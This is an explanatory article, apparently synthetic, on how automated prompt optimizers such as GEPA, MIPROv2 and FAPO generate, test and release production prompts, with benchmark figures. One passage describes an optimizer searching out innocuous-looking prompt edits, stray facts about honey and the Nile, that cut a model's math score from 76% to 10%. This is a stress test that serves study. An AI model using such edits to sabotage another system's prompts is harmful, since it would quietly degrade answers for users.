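# Machine-generated prompts in production: how the output of automated prompt optimizers is tested, reviewed and released

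## How a program comes to write a production prompt

A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites the instructions given to a language model, tries many versions on a set of examples, and returns the version that scores best. Companies now use such programs to write some of the instructions for their chatbots, search tools and document-processing systems. Instructions produced this way are called generated prompts.

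Most products built on a language model open every request with a system prompt, a block of text that the developer supplies and the user usually doesn't see. It sets out the task, the available tools, the form of the answer and what to refuse. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study of deployed AI agents, found that 52% used prompts of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while some prompts exceeded 10,000.

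Many products also call the model several times per request. One call turns the user's question into a search query, another condenses the documents that come back, and a third writes the answer, with ordinary code passing text from each call to the next. Researchers refer to this arrangement as a compound AI system and to each model call as a module. Every module has its own prompt, and a poor search query in an early module can leave later ones without the documents they need. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2024) introduced a programming framework of the same name for building such systems. They complained that developers find these prompts by trial and error, and that a prompt tuned for one model or pipeline may fail in another.

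### Why wording matters

Optimizers are useful only because rewording a prompt changes what the model does, sometimes by a great deal. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, with the worst scoring about 9%. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews work in which paraphrasing an instruction reversed the ranking of two models. This sensitivity arises partly because a tokenizer can split two nearly identical strings into different tokens, which affects the whole computation that follows.

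Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a deeper cause. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal representations of them. To a first approximation, the difference in the log probability that the model gives to a particular next token is at most

‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If the model drew same-meaning prompts together internally, the second factor, the distance between them, would shrink and the outputs would have to agree. An image classifier does something like this with pictures of the same class. Liu and Chu found the reverse in language models. In Llama3.2-3B, for example, the distance grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. A large upper bound does not prove that outputs differ, and the approximation is weakest when the two points lie far apart. The better evidence is that sensitivity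 fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. They tested only small models, with at most four billion parameters.

Models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt than reported. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when their phrasing was unexpected. Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When a second language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates dropped from 0.28 to 0.005.

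That finding concerns averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators in the same study checked each answer, and only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 52%. So a reworded prompt can barely change the total score and still change which users get a right answer. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes the same worry at Dropbox about shifts in corner cases.

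Some wordings can sharply lower a model's performance in ways few engineers would predict from reading the prompt. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had their prompt optimizer search for harmful edits that left the task intact. It found a prompt with a few stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins mixed into the instructions. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of the answer.

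### The parts of an optimization run

Since reading is a poor guide, an optimizer works by measurement. It needs a metric, a function that scores each output, usually between 0 and 1. The metric may be a rule, such as an exact match with the known answer, or it may be the verdict of another model, which is then called an LLM judge. Agrawal and colleagues state the goal formally. With the model itself held constant, it comes to

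Π* = arg max E[ μ(Φ(x; Π), m) ].

Here Φ is the program, Π is the set of prompts inside it, x is an input, μ is the metric, and m is the information μ needs to check the output, such as the right answer. The optimizer searches for the prompts with the highest average score over all the inputs the program will receive.

Nobody has all those inputs, so developers make do with samples and divide them by what the optimizer may do with each:

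- The **training set** is open to it. While writing new prompts, the optimizer may read these examples, their answers and the program's failures on them.
- The **validation set**, which developers often call the dev set, serves for choosing. The optimizer runs its prompts on these examples and compares the scores, but does not use their content to write anything.
- The **held-out set** plays no part in writing or choosing. It exists to measure the result afterwards. Research papers usually call it the test set.

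A candidate is any version of the prompt that the optimizer proposes and scores. A trace is the record of one run of the program, with its inputs, intermediate outputs, tool calls and final output. To compile is to run the optimizer once on a program and save the resulting prompts as a fixed file. The term is borrowed from software compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run. In DSPy, the developer specifies a metric, passes in the program and the training examples, and saves the result to disk. The example on DSPy's home page does this in a few lines.

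### One compile from start to finish

Agrawal and colleagues printed the prompts from before and after their runs, so it is possible to follow one example. The task was HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The program had four modules, all running on GPT-4.1 Mini. The first summarized the documents retrieved by the original question, the second wrote a new search query to find what was still missing, the third summarized the new documents, and the fourth answered the question. The run used 150 questions for training and 300 for validation, with another 300 held out.

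The starting prompt for the second module, the query writer, was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." This is boilerplate built from the names of the module's inputs and output, and it does not mention that a first search has already been run.

GEPA first scored the unimproved program on the 300 validation questions, then entered a loop. In each round it took an existing candidate, picked one of the modules in rotation, and ran the program on three training questions, keeping the traces. The metric returned a number and a list of the relevant documents that the program had still not found. In a step called reflection, a language model used the current prompt, the traces and this feedback to write a revised prompt. The program then ran on the same three questions with the revised prompt. If the score rose, GEPA scored the new candidate on all 300 validation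 questions and kept it as a possible parent for later revisions; otherwise it dropped the revision. After the allotted number of runs, GEPA returned the candidate with the best validation average.

This compile used 69 reflection calls. We can estimate how many revisions passed the first test, on three training questions, from a parallel experiment on the same task with a smaller model, Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues report that it used 64 reflection calls and 6,871 runs of the program. Each full scoring takes 300 runs, so at most 22 candidates, including the starting one, could have been fully scored. About two thirds or more of the rewrites in that experiment must therefore have failed the first test.

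The optimizer's prompt for the query writer fills a page. Its instructions are to write a new query that finds documents an earlier search missed. It includes a warning against "merely paraphrasing the original question" and a procedure for spotting a larger entity behind the one in the summary. For example, if the summary covers a song and the question is about the album, the query should target the album. Most of this is sensible, and an engineer who had studied the failures might have written it.

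The prompt illustrates its advice about larger entities with a strange sample query, "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks left over from a training question about a small parish on the island. GEPA makes such leftovers likely because it instructs the reflecting model to include all "niche and domain specific factual information" in the new prompt, since the assistant may lack it later. Another part of the prompt has a heading about observations from "Examples and Feedback", but the model that runs the prompt in use is never shown the examples or the feedback.

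The program's score on the held-out questions rose from 38% to 69%. That gain is for the whole program: the optimizer also wrote long new prompts for the first summarizer and the answer writer, though it left the second summarizer's prompt unchanged. There is no separate figure for the query writer or for the line about Madeira.

### From research to production

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) presented APE, which had a model propose instructions from a few worked examples, scored each one and kept the best. APE matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 language tasks in one set. In 2023, OPRO showed the model earlier instructions with their scores and prompted it to write a better one. DSPy appeared later that year and extended the search from single prompts to whole programs. Its early optimizers mainly added demonstrations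 to the prompt, which were worked examples taken from the program's own successful runs. Reflective optimizers such as GEPA followed in 2025 and gave the rewriting model traces and written feedback as well as the score.

Businesses have followed, though it is hard to say how many. DSPy's own site lists Shopify, Databricks, Dropbox, JetBlue, Moody's, Replit, AWS, Sephora and VMware as production users, along with "dozens more". The entries vary in detail. AWS uses the framework to move prompts from larger models to smaller ones, JetBlue has several chatbots, and an older list on the site gives Sephora's use as undisclosed. These lists are weak evidence that companies use generated prompts, since a company can write its program in DSPy and never run an optimizer. First-hand accounts are stronger evidence. Jumani and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*,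 describe using GEPA on the system prompt of Dropbox's chat agent and launching the result.

The best available count suggests that only a small minority of production agents used a prompt optimizer in 2025. Among the 53 deployed agents for which *Measuring Agents in Production* has survey data, 9% did, or about five. People wrote the prompt by hand for 34% and drafted it with a language model's help for another 45%. Only one of 20 interviewed teams had explored automated optimization. Practitioners said they preferred controllable, interpretable methods that let them iterate quickly.

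### How a generated prompt differs from a human edit

That preference has some basis. If an engineer adds a sentence to a system prompt, a colleague can ask what it is for and usually get a reason, such as a customer complaint or a request from the legal department. Nobody can give that kind of reason for the Madeira line. A log may record which traces the reflecting model was given when it produced the text, which helps explain where the line came from but doesn't show that it has any effect. GEPA kept the line because the prompt containing it scored well. The score covers the whole prompt, so a useless or harmful sentence can survive if the rest of the prompt works well.

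A generated prompt is also the result of dozens of rewrites, most of which nobody is likely to read. A person revising by hand usually discards fewer drafts, and may do so for reasons unrelated to a score. The optimizer selects only by score, so anything the metric leaves out, such as tone or a legal requirement, has no influence on which version it selects.

The contrast with hand-written prompts is not a sharp one. Khattab and colleagues were describing human authors when they complained of long strings discovered through trial and error, and plenty of hand-written prompts must contain a sentence that no one on the current team can explain. Machine-written wording isn't unique to compiled prompts either, since a model helped draft the prompts of nearly half the surveyed agents. But a person read those drafts and decided to keep them, whereas a compiler selects wording by its score.

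People keep more control over a prompt optimizer than over an agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory as it works. Someone starts the run, picks the examples and sets the metric, and the optimizer returns a fixed text. That text has no effect until someone deploys it, so there is time to read it, test it against the current prompt, and reject it if necessary.

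## What each kind of optimizer can change

Some prompt optimizers return one new sentence, while others can rewrite every prompt in a program or add steps to its code. An optimizer with a wider scope can fix failures that rewording cannot, but its output takes more reading and testing before a release. The main optimizers fall roughly on a scale from APE, which varies a single instruction, to FAPO, which can rebuild the pipeline.

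### Proposing and scoring instructions

Zhou and colleagues had APE propose instructions from five worked examples of each task. APE tests all its proposals on a small random subset of the training set and drops the weak ones. It then tests the rest on new examples, so most of the computation goes to the more promising instructions. The score can be accuracy or the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Log probability can rank two instructions even when neither produces any correct answers.

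APE can also have the model write variations on the best instructions, then score them. Zhou and colleagues found that these extra rounds improved the pool overall but seldom its top instruction, so APE skips them by default.

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) got larger gains from repeated rounds with OPRO. Each round's prompt contains three random training examples and the 20 best instructions so far, listed with their scores from lowest to highest score. The model writes eight new instructions, OPRO scores them, and the best of them go into the next round's prompt.

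Yang and colleagues tested whether OPRO's repeated rounds worked better than generating all the instructions at once, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When the model wrote 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which got 60.8% of test questions right. OPRO reached 76.3% within about five rounds. A longer run found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on PaLM 2-L, an older Google model, compared with 71.8% for the well-known human-written "Let's think step by step". This comparison slightly favors OPRO because they reported whichever generated instruction had the highest test accuracy.

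OPRO shows its model which instructions scored well but gives it little information about why the others failed. When Yang and colleagues filled the prompt with examples the program had got wrong, the results were about the same as with random examples. Imitating good instructions is also risky, because small changes in wording can change the score a lot. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines them, scored 49.4%. This sensitivity is one reason OPRO writes eight instructions per round instead of one.

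### Written criticism as a "gradient"

An optimizer can get more from a failure if a model first writes down what went wrong. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes ProTeGi, an optimizer built on this idea that borrows its terms from neural network training. In neural network training, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and the weights are adjusted to reduce that error. In ProTeGi, the "gradient" is a paragraph criticizing the prompt, and the model then edits the prompt to fix the fault.

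In experiments, ProTeGi ran each prompt on 64 training examples and sorted the errors into groups of four. For each group, a language model wrote four criticisms, then one edited prompt per criticism and two paraphrases of each edit. For each original prompt, ProTeGi kept eight of the new prompts at random, scored them and carried the best four prompts into the next round, a method called beam search.

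Scoring every candidate on every example would be slow, so ProTeGi treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. One of the rules that Pryzant and colleagues tried picks the prompt p with the largest value of

Q(p) + c · √(log t / N(p)),

and tests it on a few more examples. Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score so far, N(p) is how many examples it has had, t counts the rounds of testing, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for prompts with few tests, which might be better than they look. Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi beat the starting prompt by 15.3% on average and an APE-style search by 3.9%. With only 150 test examples per task, the smaller margin is shaky.

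ProTeGi improves one prompt. In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to programs with many model calls by passing the criticism backwards. For a program with a single call, a model first explains how the answer should change to satisfy the evaluation, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer. A third call rewrites the prompt. In a larger program, the feedback on any piece of text v comes from every later text w that the program computed from it:

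∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇(v, w, ∂L/∂w).

L is the final evaluation, and ∇ is a model call that turns criticism of w into criticism of v. The ⋃ sign means TextGrad collects the comments into one list, because comments can't be added like numbers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor.

On one reasoning task, TextGrad turned a generic request to think step by step into instructions to list each item with its quantity, sum the list, and then check the count. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. TextGrad can also optimize a single answer, such as a piece of code or a molecule, in which case the run produces no prompt to deploy.

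*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found neither of two effects that should appear if written feedback behaves like a gradient, namely worse results from wrong training answers and overfitting from long training on a few examples. The tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. Replacing the correct training answers with wrong ones caused no significant drop in any of 12 comparisons. Ten passes over the same 30 training questions produced no overfitting, and a model trained on consistently wrong answers never learned to give them.

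Melcer and colleagues also replaced the chain of criticisms with a single request to write a better prompt. The chain did significantly better in one of six comparisons, the one on the liar puzzles. They think that this kind of optimization mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning at length or answering in the expected form, and rarely a lesson from any one question. That would explain why wrong answers did so little harm. Results on the liar puzzles did get worse when the correct answers were left out.

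One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts for these puzzles contained a false rule. The right answer is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer far too often. During one run, a second model judging the answers wrongly held that three characters were all telling the truth, although the status of one could not be known. The written feedback generalized this mistake into a rule that the puzzles always have definite answers, and the rule went into the prompt. Accuracy rose because the model's "unknown" answers had usually been wrong. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section with this rule stood out.

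The study's evidence is weaker for optimizers that check each new prompt on a validation set, as most do in practice. Those configurations had only five runs each, which gave a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect, compared with 30 runs and a 79% chance for the others. Melcer and colleagues also used a single model. They note that OPRO kept improving over many rounds with older models, and suggest that newer ones write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt. The lesson for reviewers is to treat the criticisms in an optimizer's log with caution, because a prompt can improve for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis that produced it.

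### Choosing instructions and demonstrations together

MIPRO varies both the instructions and the demonstrations for every module in a program. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues introduced it in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), and the version in current use is MIPROv2. A program with several modules gets one score at the end, and when the answer is wrong, that score doesn't show which prompt was at fault. MIPRO addresses this difficulty.

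The simplest remedy is to change one module at a time, but Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found in early experiments that this took much longer and worked no better. They also extended OPRO by recording the whole program's score next to each module's instruction, which assumes that the program's score is a good enough measure of each instruction.

MIPRO instead prepares all its candidate instructions and demonstrations before choosing among them. It first collects several sets of demonstrations for each module from the program's own successful runs. A model then writes several instructions for each module, working from a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some demonstrations. Finally, MIPRO searches for the best combination without changing any of the texts.

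With ten instructions and ten demonstration sets per module, a four-module program has 100 million possible combinations. MIPRO uses a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts how well an untried combination will score from the results of those already tried. The surrogate, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, compares the choices common in high-scoring trials with those common in low-scoring ones to choose the next combination to try. MIPRO scores that combination on a small random batch of examples and updates the surrogate. Periodically, it takes the combinations with the best average scores and tests them on the full set of examples. At the end, it returns the best of these.

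MIPRO beat the baseline optimizers on five of seven programs running on Llama3-8B, by up to 13% in accuracy. Demonstrations often brought the largest gains, though instructions mattered more when the task had conditional rules. The method's main limitation is that it cannot use what it learns late in the search to reword the instructions. If every proposed instruction misses the same rule, the surrogate model can only pick the best of them.

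### GEPA's search

GEPA keeps writing prompts throughout the run, following the same loop as the HotpotQA example above. Its feedback can include any text the metric produces while computing a score, such as a compiler's error messages. It can also include human graders' explanations of their ratings.

The loop leaves open which existing candidate to revise next. Always taking the one with the best average is an obvious choice, but it tends to spend the budget on small variations of a single approach. GEPA looks at the validation examples one by one. Suppose that three candidates have these scores on four examples:

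| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA first finds which candidates have the top score on each example. A has it on examples 1, 2 and 3, tied with C on 2 and 3, and B alone has it on example 4. GEPA then drops any candidate that is dominated, meaning that another candidate scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA drops C, even though C's average is twice B's. From the remaining candidates, called the Pareto front, GEPA picks the next parent at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score. A has three and B has one, so their chances are 3/4 and 1/4.

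GEPA keeps B in the draw because B can do something that A cannot, and a revision of B might keep that ability while fixing the rest. GEPA still makes its final choice by average score, so it would return A if the run ended here. Agrawal and colleagues compared this selection rule with two others on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. GEPA gained 12.4 points over the starting program with this rule, 6.1 when it always revised the best candidate, and 5.1 with a four-candidate beam like ProTeGi's.

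The test for accepting a new candidate is looser. A revision that beats its parent on the three training examples joins the pool regardless of its full validation score. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that such a candidate may do no better than its parent on the full validation set. GEPA also takes its training examples in shuffled order, regardless of the parent's weaknesses. Their variant replaces at most one of the three examples with one chosen to target a known weakness, and it reached higher average validation scores than GEPA on six benchmarks with the same budget.

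Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other optimizers on six tasks. The table gives percentage scores on held-out questions with GPT-4.1 Mini. HoVer tests whether a program finds the evidence for a claim, IFBench tests how well it follows precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without leaking private details. AIME and LiveBench-Math are sets of math problems.

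| Task | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

GEPA came first on every task, but its gains were uneven, and HotpotQA accounted for over 40% of the total. Without HotpotQA, GEPA's average gain falls from 12.2 points to 8.4 and MIPROv2's from 5.6 to 2.8, so GEPA still leads. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain there amounts to three more problems solved. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, later found no HotpotQA gain from GEPA on two newer models.

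GEPA's optional Merge step combines the best module prompts from two separate lines of revisions. It raised the average to 66.4 on GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 on Qwen3 8B.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9% and GRPO 48.9%, although GRPO did better on AIME. GEPA ran the program about 1,800 to 7,100 times per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Most of GEPA's runs were used to score candidates on the validation set.

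GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, mainly because MIPROv2 puts several complete demonstrations into each prompt. Shorter prompts cost less per request and take less time to read. GEPA also did better with instructions alone than MIPROv2 did with instructions and demonstrations, which reverses what Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had found about demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues credit both GEPA's design and newer models, which are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own errors.

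Agrawal and colleagues also took prompts optimized entirely with Qwen3 8B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts averaged 62.0%, nine points above the starting prompts and higher than prompts that MIPROv2 or TextGrad had optimized directly for GPT-4.1 Mini. This is encouraging, given the complaint by DSPy's developers that a prompt tuned for one model may fail in another. But about half the total gain again came from HotpotQA, and the transferred prompts added only about one point on LiveBench-Math.

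### Limited edits to a skill document

GEPA's reflecting model may replace a module's whole prompt in one revision. That can delete a useful rule along with a bad one, and it makes the two versions hard to compare. Pryzant and colleagues also let the model set the size of each edit in ProTeGi, and left step size to future work.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) edits a single skill, a document of procedures and advice that an AI agent reads before it starts a task. It doesn't change the agent's model or tools. (This Yang is Yifan Yang of Microsoft; Chengrun Yang of Google DeepMind led the OPRO work.)

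In each step of SkillOpt, the agent attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill. A second model reads the traces in small, separate batches of successes and failures, and proposes edits that each add, delete or replace a passage. SkillOpt merges duplicate edits, ranks the results by expected usefulness and applies the highest-ranked ones, up to a limit that falls from four to two over the run. Yang and colleagues call this limit a textual learning rate, after the setting that controls how far a neural network's weights move in each training step.

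The edited skill must then score higher on a separate set of tasks, and a tie counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues call these tasks held-out, but SkillOpt uses them to choose between versions, so they are a validation set in the sense used here. GEPA has no comparable requirement for joining its pool. SkillOpt records the edits that fail and shows them to the second model later in the same pass through the training tasks, so that the model can avoid proposing them again.

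Once per pass, SkillOpt also compares the old and new skills on the same 20 tasks and writes longer-term advice into a part of the document that ordinary edits cannot change. This advice must pass the same validation test as any other edit.

SkillOpt's finished skills were 300 to 2,000 tokens long and contained only one to four accepted edits. For each step, SkillOpt also saves a report of which edits it applied or skipped, so a reviewer can trace each change to the step that made it.

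SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's average score over six benchmarks from 58.8% with no skill to 82.3%. It came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software that Yang and colleagues tried. A skill written by a human expert can produce some of that improvement. On a spreadsheet benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% with no skill, 72.9% with an expert-written one and 80.7% with SkillOpt's.

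There is only weak evidence that the edit limit raises accuracy. Removing it lowered scores by about two to four points on three benchmarks. But allowing 16 edits per step did about as well as allowing four, or better. Two sets of results for what appears to be the same four-edit setting also differ by almost five points on the math benchmark. The protected advice seems to matter more. When Yang and colleagues removed it, along with the optimizer's private notes on which edits had worked, the spreadsheet score fell from 77.5% to 55.0%. The stronger argument for small edits is that people can review them one at a time.

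Skills trained for one agent or model had mixed success with another. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 81.8% with a spreadsheet skill that SkillOpt had trained in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, slightly more than with a skill trained in Claude Code itself. Another spreadsheet skill, trained for GPT-5.4, raised the score of the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano by only three points, while a skill trained directly on the smaller model raised it by 19.

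### Changing the pipeline itself

Changing prompts cannot fix every failure. If a program searches for documents three times but a fourth search is needed, better wording is unlikely to find the answer. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Code control of the whole pipeline, with permission to edit its prompts, settings, and the number and order of its steps.

FAPO starts with a document where the developers state what the agent may change. The agent turns this into a scope contract and runs the program on the training examples, keeping the output of every step. A helper agent sorts the failures by the step where they began and judges whether a prompt edit could fix them. The main agent then proposes one change. The agent must try prompt edits first, and may change settings or structure only when prompt edits have stopped helping, the failures point to a structural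 cause and the contract allows it.

Another agent reviews each proposal before it runs. It checks that the change stays within the contract, keeps the placeholders where the program inserts its inputs, copies no test data and does not alter the scoring. FAPO saves every version, accepted or not, as a new file. The main agent can read individual training examples but gets only average scores for the validation and held-out sets. Even an average from the held-out set could influence an agent's next change, so a stricter setup would withhold it until the run is over.

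The HotpotQA run with GPT-4.1 Mini helps explain where gains on that task come from. The helper agent sorted the failures into 13 answers that were nearly right but too wordy, eight refusals and 17 wrong answers. The task counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so extra words make it wrong. A rule to keep answers brief raised the validation score from 39% to 66%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70%. GEPA had reached a similar score on the same kind of program with far longer prompts. Much of its gain may therefore have come from the form of the answers, and relatively little from its page of advice on search queries.

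Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks and three models, averaging three runs of each. FAPO won 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its average lead over all 18 was 14.1 points. The lead was much larger where FAPO changed the structure, averaging 33.8 points in the six comparisons on HoVer and IFBench. In the other 12, FAPO changed only prompts, and its average lead works out at 4.3 points, with GEPA slightly ahead on AIME.

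On HoVer, FAPO added one or two more rounds of search and a way to recover documents that the earlier rounds missed. On IFBench, it added ordinary code that forces the answer to meet the stated constraints. IFBench's scorer checks only those constraints, so the scores cannot show whether the code made the answers worse in other ways. A team that shipped such a change would need to test for that separately.

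FAPO's results also varied a lot from run to run. With Gemma 3-12B on IFBench, it averaged 62% with a standard deviation of 29 points. According to Kassianik and colleagues, the large spreads mostly reflect whether a run found a structural fix. One poor run is therefore weak evidence that no fix exists.

Each optimizer leaves a different kind of result for the people who have to approve it:

| Optimizer | What varies | What stays fixed | What guides the search | What the reviewer receives |
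|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE, OPRO | One instruction | The model and the rest of the program | Scores on training examples; in OPRO, also earlier instructions with their scores | An instruction, from a few words to a paragraph |
| ProTeGi, TextGrad | The text of a prompt; in TextGrad, any text in the program | Model weights and program structure | Written criticism of errors, plus scores | A rewritten prompt, and the criticisms if the team logged them |
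| MIPROv2 | The instruction and demonstrations of each module | Model weights, program structure and, after the first stage, the proposed texts | A surrogate model's predictions from earlier scores | Instructions with several full demonstrations per module |
| GEPA | The instruction of each module | Model weights and program structure | Traces, written feedback and scores on each validation example | New instructions for each changed module, often a page long |
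| SkillOpt | One skill document, by a few edits per step | The agent's model, tools and surrounding software | Traces, rejected edits and a strict validation test | A short document and a record of each edit |
| FAPO | Prompts, then settings, then the pipeline's structure | The task model, the scoring and anything the scope contract protects | Failures sorted by step, plus average validation scores | Changed prompts and possibly changed code, with a file for every version tried |

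## Deciding whether optimization is worth running

An optimizer can help only if a program fails because of its prompts, and programs often fail for other reasons. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimization methods with Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, running each method three times on each of four tasks. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimized prompt. Yet on one task all six methods beat that prompt, by up to 6.8 points. The task seems to matter more than the choice of optimizer.

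Headroom is the quantity to estimate before running an optimizer. Giummarra and colleagues define it as the best score any prompt could reach minus the current score, with the model, its settings and the scoring unchanged. Nobody can measure it exactly, because an untried prompt might always do better. Little headroom is suggested by any of three signs, which are that the score is already high, that careful hand-written prompts don't raise it, or that gains on the validation set disappear on held-out examples. In their tests on HotpotQA, a carefully engineered prompt scored about two points below a one-line prompt on both models, and the optimizer GEPA produced no gain. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised one model from 85% to 91% and the other from 83% to 90%.

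The room for improvement also depends on the starting prompt. Those runs all began from a one-sentence prompt. In a pilot that began from a hand-tuned prompt, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt found any improvement. Published gains over such a short prompt are therefore a poor guide for a team that has already spent months tuning its own.

### Three kinds of missing performance

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, sort headroom by what stands between the model and a better score:

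- Knowledge: the model lacks a fact or an ability that the task needs.
- Physical limits: a cap on length cuts off the input or the output.
- Protocol: the model can do the task but gets the format wrong, breaks the required structure or misreads an instruction.

Some argue that prompt optimization can fix only protocol errors. Missing knowledge calls for document retrieval, further training or a stronger model, and output that gets cut off calls for a higher length limit.

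They tested the first two kinds directly. When they capped answers at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, the score fell to 0.15 and none of six optimization approaches raised it. That cap was severe, and asking for shorter answers might help under a milder one. To test missing knowledge, they used 90 very hard expert questions, about 10% of which the model could answer. All six approaches got two or three right out of 30. GEPA added rules about chemical notation and approximations in physics to the prompt, but they didn't help. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt.

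Yang and Li ran no separate experiment on protocol errors, so the best support for that part of the typology comes from other studies. Zhang and colleagues found that optimization helped only when the task rewarded a format that the model could produce but did not use by default. Kassianik and colleagues got most of their HotpotQA gain from a rule to keep answers brief. Giummarra and colleagues reported that one model's new MATH-500 prompt required exact values instead of decimals and showed how to write multiple-choice answers. But they classified the other model's gain as a rise in correct answers rather than better presentation, so prompts may also fix other kinds of errors.

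Knowledge and protocol can also be hard to separate. A model lacks a particular company's definition of an active customer, but one sentence in the prompt can supply it. An optimizer can add that sentence only if the definition appears in its examples or feedback.

### Null results and a collapse

Yang and Li's main experiments used qwen3.8-flash, a model that reasons before it answers, on financial analysis, contract extraction and mathematics. They tried four kinds of optimizer. The first divides a prompt into components, such as the role, the constraints and the output rules, and swaps in alternatives. The second does the same but favors swaps suggested by a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses. The other two, GEPA and ESPO, rewrite the text freely, but ESPO accepts a rewrite only if it passes a statistical test.

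The component search started from two places: the ordinary starting prompt, and a version already altered by rules based on the model's profile. For example, one rule tightens the format instructions for a model that often produces invalid structured data. The table gives average held-out scores:

| Task | Starting prompt, no search | Search from the starting prompt | Search from the profile rules |
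|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.309 |
| Contract extraction | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.704 |
| Mathematics | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.777 |

When the search began from the starting prompt, GEPA gained only 0.002 on the financial task, well within the noise, and ESPO made no significant difference either.

Searching from the profile rules was much worse. Of five runs on the financial task that differed only in their random seed, three collapsed to about 0.13, near the metric's minimum. The other two reached about 0.57, still ten points below the unoptimized prompt. Yang and Li credit the division into components with preventing such collapses, but by their own description both searches used it, so the profile rules seem the more likely cause. Yang and Li also propose a deployment gate that compares each new prompt with the old one before release.

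These small experiments each used, by default, 5 development examples, 8 validation examples and 20 held-out examples, with a search budget of 8. DSPy recommends 200 or more examples for longer MIPROv2 runs, and GEPA's original HotpotQA run had 450 for training and validation. With only eight validation examples, a search could easily miss a better prompt. Yang and Li treat differences under 0.01 as noise because scores varied by about that much when they retested the same prompt on the same examples. That margin doesn't account for variation due to which 20 examples were held out. Their null results are good evidence that a quick search seldom improves a strong reasoning model's performance, but weak evidence about larger searches.

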